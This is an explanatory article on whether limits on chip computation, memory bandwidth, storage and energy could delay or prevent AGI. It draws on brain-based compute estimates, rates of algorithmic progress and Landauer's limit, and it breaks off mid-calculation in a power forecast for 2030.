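# Whether limits on computing, moving data and storing it stand in the way of artificial general intelligence

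## What a hardware bottleneck is, and the parts of an AI computer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Some researchers and commentators argue that hardware will delay or prevent AGI because chips calculate too slowly, the links between them move data too slowly, or storage devices hold too little. The usual proposed solutions are quantum computers, faster networks and DNA storage. Whether any of these limits matters depends on how much computing, data movement and storage AGI would need, and how much machines can provide. Engineers can measure what machines can provide, but nobody knows well what AGI would need.

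The idea that hardware sets the pace of AI progress is old. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) claimed that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster machines, and he expected cheap machines to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Today's pessimists agree with Moravec that hardware is the bottleneck, but not that waiting will remove it.

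A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training computes those numbers from data, and inference runs the finished model to get an answer. Training takes weeks, while inference must finish in seconds or less when a user is waiting for a reply (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

Both consist mostly of additions and multiplications. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one such operation on numbers that may have fractional parts. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Rubin, Nvidia's current AI chip, does 50 million billion operations a second in the coarse 4-bit arithmetic that suits inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A person doing one operation a second would need about 1.6 billion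 years to do as many as Rubin does in one second.

Confusing the total amount of computation with its speed can hide a huge difference in the hardware needed. *The road to artificial general intelligence*, a briefing by MIT Technology Review Insights that the chip designer Arm sponsored, says AGI might need more than $10^{16}$ teraflops but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. If the figure is a total, it equals $10^{28}$ FLOP, which a site with 40,000 Rubin chips could complete in 83 days at the peak training speed NVIDIA specifies. If it is a speed, reaching it would take seven million such sites.

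### From storage to the next chip

A model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes (GB). When nobody is using it, the model sits in storage, typically on flash, the kind of memory that keeps photographs on a phone. One flash card holds about 4,000 GB, so the model fits easily. But by Ma and Patterson's ballpark figures, the card can be read at only 4 GB a second, so reading the whole model takes 100 seconds.

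Those 4 GB a second are the card's bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second. For comparison, a home broadband line of 100 megabits a second takes almost seven minutes to download a 5 GB film. Latency is the delay before the first data arrive. A van carrying a thousand full flash cards on a five-hour drive has an average bandwidth of over 200 GB a second, but its latency is five hours because no data arrive until the drive ends.

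The parameters go from storage to the main memory of the host, the ordinary computer that accelerators plug into. An accelerator is a chip for AI arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). The parameters then cross a link to the accelerator's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside it, and this link is much slower than HBM. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google's guide *How To Scale Your Model*, lists the link at 16 GB a second in each direction on one generation of TPU, whose HBM runs at about 1,200 GB a second. The parameters then pass from HBM into a small memory on the chip itself, roughly 22 times faster than HBM, and from there into the circuits that multiply.

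A Rubin chip has 288 GB of HBM, but the model needs 400 GB, so engineers split it over two or more chips, which then have to exchange partial results. NVIDIA lists 14.4 terabytes (TB) a second for the direct chip-to-chip links of a four-GPU tray, or 3.6 TB a second per GPU. That is about a sixth of the 22 TB a second at which each chip reads its own HBM. The wider network carries 1.6 terabits, or 0.2 TB, a second per GPU. Distance also adds latency. An exercise in the Google guide assumes about a microsecond for each hop from one TPU to its neighbour. For a message of a few bytes, that delay is nearly all of the transfer time, so more bandwidth would hardly help.

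The table compares the levels of memory and storage. The memory and flash figures come from Ma and Patterson. The DNA figures come from *Tiny DNA capsules could one day hold 50 PB each* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report on capsules for long-term archives.

| Level | Capacity | Bandwidth | Delay before data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stack of HBM, beside the accelerator | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds |
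| One module of main memory, in the host | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | tens of microseconds |
| One DNA capsule | 100,000 GB | not announced | minutes |

If a 100-nanosecond read from main memory took one second, then on the same scale a read from flash would take several minutes and a one-minute retrieval from DNA would take nineteen years.

Slow steps do little harm if they are rare. An operator loads our 400 GB model from the flash card once, when starting the system, so the 100-second delay is not repeated. Data has to move from HBM to the arithmetic circuits constantly, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for a single user it has to read all its parameters for every token. Two Rubin chips, reading at full speed, need at least 9 milliseconds per token for that. Limits on storage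 and memory can therefore look alike in a table of specifications but affect an AI system very differently.

### What counts as a bottleneck

*How to Scale Your Model*, a Google guide, sorts the limits on a large system into computation, communication and memory. One of its exercises shows how these limits combine. A table of numbers of about 16 GB is spread across the host memory of 16 TPUs, and the system must bring all of it to one chip and multiply it there by a small batch of data. Copying the table from the hosts to the chips takes 66 milliseconds, gathering it on one chip takes 150, reading it from HBM takes 19, and the arithmetic takes 1.3. Because the machine can overlap these steps, the total is roughly the time of the slowest one, 150 to 200 milliseconds.

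Arithmetic circuits ten times faster would change almost nothing here. Links between chips that were ten times faster would cut the gathering to 15 milliseconds, but the job would still take 66, because the copy from the hosts would now be slowest. A tenfold improvement in the right place buys a bit more than a twofold gain. (The exercise is deliberately lopsided, since the chip uses each number only a few times. In training, each number that arrives takes part in many multiplications, and arithmetic counts for far more.)

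The same reasoning applies to the development of AGI as to one job on one machine. A bottleneck is the constraint that sets the pace now, so the test is to imagine it ten times looser and ask whether AGI would come sooner. A tenfold change is large but plausible. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor in training and 5 times as fast in inference. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take somewhat less than two generations of chips.

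Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires a training run of 10,000 units of computation and an undiscovered learning method. The largest run anyone can afford today is 100 units, and that figure grows tenfold every five years, so the required run will be affordable in ten years. At their present pace, researchers will find the method in fifteen. If they had ten times as much computation today, they could afford the run in five years, but AGI would still arrive in year fifteen. The method is therefore the bottleneck, even though computation is also scarce. If the search for the method went ten times faster instead, researchers would find it in eighteen months, and AGI would arrive in year ten because computation would then be the bottleneck.

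The story treats the two constraints as independent, but they may well not be. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, mentions some evidence that developing new algorithms depends on growing computation, presumably because researchers need it to try out ideas. If so, ten times the computation would also shorten the search for the method, and computation would pass the test after all. Much of the disagreement about hardware and AGI is about how strong this dependence is.

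The test also resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. Epoch AI, in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, treats "compute" as the input that limits the rate of progress. Yet *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, concludes that the binding constraints are memory and software, "not a shortage of compute". *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls data movement the dominant bottleneck. Epoch AI is counting the total computation that goes into a model, which a developer can raise with better memory, more chips or more money. The hardware papers are about which part of a machine holds back the rest. These findings can both be right, and neither means that AGI is out of reach. Even with compute as the limiting input, Epoch AI expects the computation in the largest training runs to keep growing exponentially to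 2030.

### Impossible, later or dearer

Writers who say that hardware "limits" AI may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that hardware makes AGI impossible. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, has called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers". A milder claim is that hardware delays AGI. The newsletter TheSequence, for example, gives the present approach a chance of reaching AGI by about 2030 and expects computing bottlenecks to force a turn to new algorithms after that. The mildest claim is that hardware makes AGI more expensive.

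These claims need very different evidence. Showing that AGI is impossible requires finding a limit that no design can pass and showing that AGI lies above it. Showing a delay requires only comparing two rates of growth, and showing a higher price requires only adding up the costs. Most of the published complaints about hardware are evidence about cost. In *AI is hitting a wall*, an article for the World Economic Forum, the electrical engineer Kaushik Roy describes the "memory wall", the widening gap between how fast chips calculate and how fast memory can supply them with data. He says it slows performance, drives up costs and ultimately limits progress. The first two points are about machines that already exist. The last needs a further premise about how much people are willing to pay, because a developer whose chips spend half their time waiting for data can buy twice as many, if the money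 and the chips are available and the links between them keep up. Higher costs cause a delay when no one will pay them, and AGI becomes impossible only if the supply of hardware permanently stops growing before it reaches what AGI needs.

### The argument in four premises

Few authors spell out the case that hardware stands in the way of AGI. Put together from its usual parts, it runs like this:

1. AGI needs far more computation than today's systems use.
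2. The supply of computation will not reach that amount in time.
3. Better algorithms will not close the gap.
4. No new technology will lift the limit.

If "in time" means "by the date that optimists give", the conclusion is that AGI will be delayed, and if it means "ever", the conclusion is that AGI is impossible. The argument has the same form if memory bandwidth or storage replaces computation, though the premises may become much less plausible. The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, someone who accepts that AGI takes a thousand times today's computation can still expect it soon if chips or algorithms are improving fast enough.

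"I don't think compute is the bottleneck," François Chollet told MIT Technology Review Insights. "The bottleneck is really ideas." Chollet co-created the ARC Prize, a contest built on puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. He thinks the right ideas will by definition use computation efficiently, because he regards intelligence as efficiency. His view contradicts the third premise and makes the first depend on which ideas people have. Epoch AI instead holds that the most important algorithms were the ones that let developers use more computation, though it lists this among its key uncertainties. It also says that nobody knows how much more scaling AGI would take, or whether scaling will be enough without major new algorithms. The first premise therefore remains open even among people who think computation matters most.

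The popular remedies fall under the fourth premise. In 2019 the World Economic Forum's *How the future of computing can make or break the AI revolution* said that the physical limits of transistors and the cost of moving and storing data were holding AI back, and described quantum computing as gaining ground. Chen and colleagues included quantum processors and optical links in their ten-year plan for AI hardware. Embedded Computing Design's *A Co-Development for the AI Age* (2026) warns that there may not be enough storage for AI's expansion and presents a DNA storage company's chip as a response. The Quantum Insider's *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a guest post, presents quantum machines and DNA together as the successors to silicon.

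That last post claims less than its title suggests. It proposes quantum computers for simulation and DNA for long-term archiving, neither of which is the same as training or running a large model. A remedy can only help with the limit it acts on. Denser archives do not speed up multiplication, and a faster processor of any kind may just spend more time waiting for memory.

A shortage of training text is not a hardware limit, though the two are often discussed together. Epoch AI expects high-quality human-written text to become scarce. Storage is not the bottleneck by the tenfold test, because having ten times more of it would not increase the amount of text people have written. Computation can ease the shortage somewhat, since developers can run models to generate new training data. Epoch AI thinks this generated data, together with images and other kinds of data, should be enough for training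 until 2030.

The definition of AGI determines how demanding the first premise is. Epoch AI's definition requires a system to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human, so physical abilities are not needed. MIT Technology Review Insights reproduces a list of abilities that includes fine motor skills and navigating without instructions, which require a system to react in real time. Roy points out that a rescue drone cannot always send its data to a distant data centre and wait for a reply, so it needs onboard hardware that its battery can power. Latency and power then become limits even if training is not one. OpenAI's definition, as the same briefing reports it, requires outperforming humans at economically valuable work. A single laboratory system would arguably not be enough for that, so the hardware to run many copies would matter too. The required reliability also matters, and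 tim_dettmers would change his forecast if AGI were allowed to make "stupid mistakes" and only had to do better than people on average.

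## How much computation general intelligence might need

Researchers can estimate how much computation AGI needs in two ways. They can look at the human brain, the only general intelligence we know of, or extrapolate from how existing models improve with more computation. Both methods give very imprecise estimates.

### Counting synapses

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method was to estimate the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. He reasoned that other processes inside a cell affect the brain's work only if they change those signals.

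A brain cell, or neuron, signals by firing a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, which sets how far an arriving spike pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses in total.

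The average firing rate is harder to pin down. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed that rate throughout the brain. But spikes cost energy. Carlsmith gives most weight to calculations like that of Lennie (2003), who found that 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. He then counts one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, because in the simplest model the spike just adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's running total:

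$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}\text{ synapses}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ spikes/s}) \times 1\text{ FLOP} = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{15}\text{ FLOP/s}$$

Computation is also needed to model when neurons fire and how they change as the brain learns. Allowing for both, Carlsmith finds $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he sees less than a 10% chance that they require more than $10^{21}$.

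These are estimates of how much computation is enough, and the minimum may be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to cross that river, but a better design might use far fewer.

The shakiest number is the single FLOP per spike. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgets at least 40 for the way a spike's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates a second before anyone counts the FLOPs in each. Among the published figures that Carlsmith collects, Tim Dettmers's from 2015 is about $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, and Henry Markram's for a molecular simulation in real time is $4 \times 10^{29}$. (Markram's figure is for copying a brain molecule by molecule, which nobody has to do in order to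 get its work done.)

Experts disagree partly because some trust simple models of the brain until someone shows that they leave out something important, while others assume the full biology matters until someone shows that a simplification works. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this. Biologists mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but as of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

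The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the computation needed to match it. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for each irreversible operation, such as erasing a bit. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can perform at most about $10^{22}$ of these operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more than about $10^{22}$ FLOP/s.

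### The brain against one chip

In 2020 Carlsmith pointed to the V100, an Nvidia chip that did about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. Rubin does $5 \times 10^{16}$ in 4-bit arithmetic, which is coarser than the 8-bit arithmetic he guessed would be adequate. At peak speed, one Rubin chip does 50 times his central figure, and two reach the top of his plausible range. Reaching $10^{21}$ FLOP/s would take 20,000 chips, half the number at the 40,000-chip site in the earlier example. If the brain is any guide, raw arithmetic for running an AGI is not in short supply.

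Carlsmith assumes throughout that memory and communication don't limit computation, though he warns that in practice they often do. At one byte per synapse, a model of the brain's synapses would take up 100 to 1,000 TB and fill the high-bandwidth memory of roughly 350 to 3,500 Rubin chips. Memory would limit such a model long before arithmetic did.

### From running a brain to training one

Creating a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that classifies images. It uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP per image but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much. One crude estimate of the computation needed to train a mind is $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is what a brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would do in a billion seconds, or 32 years.

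Developers have already trained models with far more than the $10^{24}$ FLOP estimated for 32 years of brain activity. Published estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 20 times as much, and that of xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, 500 times as much. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, 32 years of brain activity come to $10^{26}$ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training. There seem to be no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

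If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, developers would already have enough computation, but today's machines learn less efficiently. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Nobody knows how much of evolution's work an AI developer would have to repeat.

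Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to put numbers on the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report, used brain-based running costs to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, which is not quite the same as AGI. For a system trained by the methods of 2020, the central calculation is roughly:

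$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{FLOP/s to run} \times \text{seconds per data point} \times \text{number of data points}$$

A data point here is one attempt that the system can learn from. If it learns by guessing the next word, an attempt takes about a second. If it can only learn to run a company by running one and seeing whether it survives, an attempt takes years. Cotra calls the length of an attempt the horizon. A system that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and needs, purely for illustration, ten trillion data points would take $10^{28}$ FLOP to train with one-second attempts, 20 times as much as Grok 4. With three-year attempts, it would take about $10^{36}$ FLOP, two billion times as much as Grok 4. Money and a few years' growth in hardware would be enough to reach $10^{28}$ FLOP, but if training needed $10^{36}$, the first premise would be true by a huge margin.

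Cotra spread 90% of her probability over several biological hypotheses and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post comparing her assumptions with tournament forecasters', she then combined the result with forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date was around 2050. The computation requirement behind it covers many orders of magnitude, so the median is less precise than it may look.

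### Extrapolating from existing models

The other approach leaves the brain out. AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that model $m$ scores on benchmark $b$ as follows:

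$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, which is similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

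A second equation, $C = k \log F + b$, relates capability to computation. Here $F$ is the training computation, $k$ is how much capability extra computation adds, and $b$ now stands for the quality of the algorithms rather than the benchmark. In principle, one could put in the capability of an AGI and solve for $F$. But nobody knows what that capability is on this scale. $k$ is uncertain too, and an error in it changes the exponent of the answer. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, points out in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the main estimate of $k$ relies on 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

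Ho and colleagues extrapolate over time instead. If the trend holds, they expect the best models of October 2028 to do tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast depends on hardware and algorithms both improving as before, and it isn't an estimate of how much computation AGI needs. A system could also do many such tasks and still lack some of the abilities that AGI requires.

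Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates how much computation it would take to train a language model whose long texts a reader could not tell from a person's. It extrapolates from the regular way in which language models predict text more accurately as their training grows. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, presumably because a system could do people's work without imitating them so perfectly. To correct for this, it shrinks the whole distribution by a factor of 5/7 around $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the factor applies to the exponent, as seems likely, this judgement call lowers an estimate of $10^{32}$ FLOP a hundredfold, to $10^{30}$.

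I don't think either approach can establish the first premise, because general intelligence may need less computation than xAI has already used or far more than any budget could buy.

### Better algorithms as a substitute for hardware

The third premise is that better algorithms will not close the gap. Algorithmic progress here means a fall in the training computation needed to reach a given capability. If a new method needs a third of the computation, a developer's existing chips can do what previously took three times as many. Researchers multiply the actual training computation by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute".

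The most widely cited rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a given performance fell by about 3× a year. At that rate, the number of years $t$ in which better algorithms do as much as a hundredfold increase in hardware is:

$$3^t = 100, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2$$

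In a little over four years, then, a system that takes 100 times Grok 4's computation to train today would take only as much as Grok 4 did. Cotra assumed that requirements halve about every two and a half years, and at that rate the same hundredfold reduction would take almost 17 years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho repeats the criticism that underestimating this progress may have made Cotra's median date more than a decade too late. He adds that her more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

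Newer estimates of the rate range from much lower to much higher. Ho and colleagues get about 6× a year from their capability scale, and Scher gets 16× or 60× depending on how he averages. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports 1.57×, based on experiments that combined the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Years for a hundredfold gain |
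|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, in small training runs | 1.57× | 10.2 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks | 6× | 2.6 |
| Scher, median | Least computation that matches an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted mean | The same | 60× | 1.1 |

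The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. The 3× figure covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's figures also include gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. His method doesn't count the extra computation that reasoning models use each time they answer.

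A bigger difference is that Scher measures progress in catching up with existing models. Once someone has built a capable model, others can train smaller models on its output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. This relied on BERT having already been trained. A catch-up rate of 60× helps us estimate how soon a second developer could build AGI, but is little help in estimating when the first one could. The lower rates are therefore more relevant to whether hardware delays AGI.

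The data are also thin. Scher fits a separate trend for each level of capability, and his rates run from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The 30,000× trend starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less computation, but algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. Scher knows this, and his overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The 3× estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, and it assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any one time, which is plainly false. Anson Ho's own guess, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

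### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against the four-year calculation's assumption that algorithms and hardware are interchangeable. The researchers trained small language models with and without the innovations of the past decade and measured how much computation each innovation saved. Most cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested innovations cut it by a factor of 7.9, far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

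Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM was the standard design for language before 2017, and the Transformer is the one behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale: it needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A little algebra shows how this can happen. If the LSTM's reducible error falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$ as computation $C$ grows, and the Transformer's falls faster, as $C^{-\beta}$, then the Transformer's saving grows as:

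$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ were three-quarters of $\beta$, for example, 10,000 times the computation would make the saving ten times larger without any new inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the training runs of 2023 and account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360×. The Transformer in an early form contributes 352×, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes another 3.7×. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the decade's progress may come to only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over the same period. Because training budgets for notable models grew about 4.1× a year, a gain that depended on scale would have looked like a steady stream of new ideas.

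This weakens the reply to the third premise. A developer whose hardware stopped growing could not count on a 3× gain each year from algorithms, because much of that gain may have come from the growth in hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states this point in its most extreme form.

 
The usual model makes capability the product of algorithm quality $A$ and training computation $T$. That 2026 paper considers this alternative:

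$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

If algorithm quality $A$ and computation $T$ both start at 100, capability $C$ is 10,000. Doubling only the quality of the algorithms leaves capability unchanged, because there is too little computation to use the better algorithms. Doubling only the computation doubles capability, and doubling both quadruples it. If the world worked like this, hardware would pass the tenfold test for a bottleneck, but algorithms alone would not.

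The evidence for such a strong dependence is limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained no models larger than 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of computation. A small error in the slopes would change the result a lot. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, but Patel and Han did. They found that at $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, while better models reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. They suspect that carefully selecting data matters less for large models, which have room to absorb lower-quality text. They also think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computation usable, which again ties algorithms to hardware.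 However, Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, although training computation grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do.

Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing computation gave them a reason to look for such algorithms. If hardware had stalled, they might have worked instead on methods that get more out of a fixed amount of computation. It is hard to tell from the historical record how well that would have worked, because computation kept growing throughout.

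## How much more computation chips, factories and power can supply

The second premise of the argument is that the supply of computation will not reach the level AGI needs soon enough. Physics limits how many operations a chip can do with a given amount of energy, while factories, power stations and investors limit how many chips developers can run. The physical limit is still far away, so most of the dispute is about how long the supply of chips and power can keep growing at its present pace.

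### How little energy an operation can use

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, puts the minimum heat from erasing one bit at:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. (A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second.) The heat is unavoidable because erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, and the disorder that the bit loses has to go into its surroundings.

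Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, does about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts. That is $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much of this gap engineers could close with CMOS, the technology used in practically all present chips. They can't close all of it, because a transistor that stored a bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would soon lose it to thermal noise. Reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. One operation also needs many transistors. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time, and a working chip needs more transistors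 to control the multiplier. On the H100, this overhead is roughly a factor of ten.

A chip's wires probably use more energy than its transistors. Each time a transistor switches, the chip charges a wire, and the energy needed grows with the wire's length and with the square of the voltage. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Shrinking the transistors has limited benefit, because the charge that a centimetre of wire holds at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, but at very low voltages transistors no longer switch off properly. At the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off.

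Ho and colleagues add the two costs together:

$$E_{\text{operation}} = \underbrace{Q N}_{\text{transistors}} + \underbrace{c L N V^2}_{\text{wires}}$$

$N$ is the number of transistors that switch per operation, which they assume is between 30 and 3,000. $Q$ is the energy per switch, $c$ is the capacitance per metre of wire, and $L$ is the average length of a wire. $V$ is the voltage, which they assume will fall from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1. They repeatedly drew random values from the plausible range of each quantity, and the central result was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule.

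To compare this limit with the H100, they assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, because the circuitry of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit then comes to 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way runs from about 40 times to about 1,000. (The paper gives Landauer's minimum as $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, which leaves out the $\ln 2$, but its range for the energy per switch spans a factor of 33, so the slip hardly matters.)

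Between 2010 and 2024, the efficiency of AI chips rose by about 1.28× a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take 22 years, until the mid-2040s. Developers could still do more computation after that, but only by using more electricity.

How serious that would be depends on the size of the training run. Suppose chips reached the limit, worked on 4-bit numbers at full speed and received all the power supplied. The $10^{28}$ FLOP run from the earlier example, where the system learns from one-second attempts, would need the output of a one-gigawatt power station for about 35 minutes. The $10^{36}$ FLOP run, with three-year attempts, would need all the electricity the United States generates in 14 years. So the limit would hardly matter if AGI needs a moderate amount of computation, but would put AGI out of practical reach if the most extreme estimates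 are right.

The limit applies only to ordinary chips, which throw away the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time they discharge it. Reversible circuits would recover most of that energy and avoid erasing information, so Landauer's minimum would not apply to them. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits because these would require a thorough redesign, and also exclude analogue chips, optical links and chips that calculate inside their memory.

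### Smaller transistors, coarser numbers and bigger clusters

The energy efficiency of computing, measured in operations per joule, doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. Much of the early gain came from smaller transistors, but transistors are now shrinking slowly. On a recent generation of chips, the gates that switch transistors on and off sit about 48 nanometres apart. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected a distance of 38 nanometres in 2037. Even if the spacing shrank by the same proportion in both directions, the same area of chip would hold only 1.6 times as many transistors.

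Using less precise numbers is a quicker way to speed up computation. The H100 does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, with the same transistors and power. This inflates comparisons between chip generations. Rubin's 50 million billion operations a second are 50 times the H100's figure, but Rubin's is for 4-bit numbers and the H100's is for 16-bit ones. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, the change of format accounts for a factor of four, and everything else for about 12. Developers can't repeat this for long, because 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice before they reach a single bit.

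Most of the growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers has come from making them bigger. Epoch AI found that their performance grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power use and cost doubled every year. Doubling power use while making chips 1.28 times as efficient would increase performance 2.56×, almost exactly the growth observed. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth therefore came from using more electricity. No technical limit to this kind of growth is in sight, but it requires building and paying for more power stations and chip factories.

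### The forecast of 6 gigawatts

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the computation in the largest training runs could keep growing about 4× a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would use $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4.

The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed up to 1,700 watts once networking, cooling and other equipment are included, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs:

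- Chips would be 4 times as efficient, if the 1.28× annual gain continued for six years.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the operations per watt.
- Training runs would last 3 times as long, about seven months instead of Llama's 72 days, so the same work would need a third of the power at any moment.

Together these give a factor of 24:

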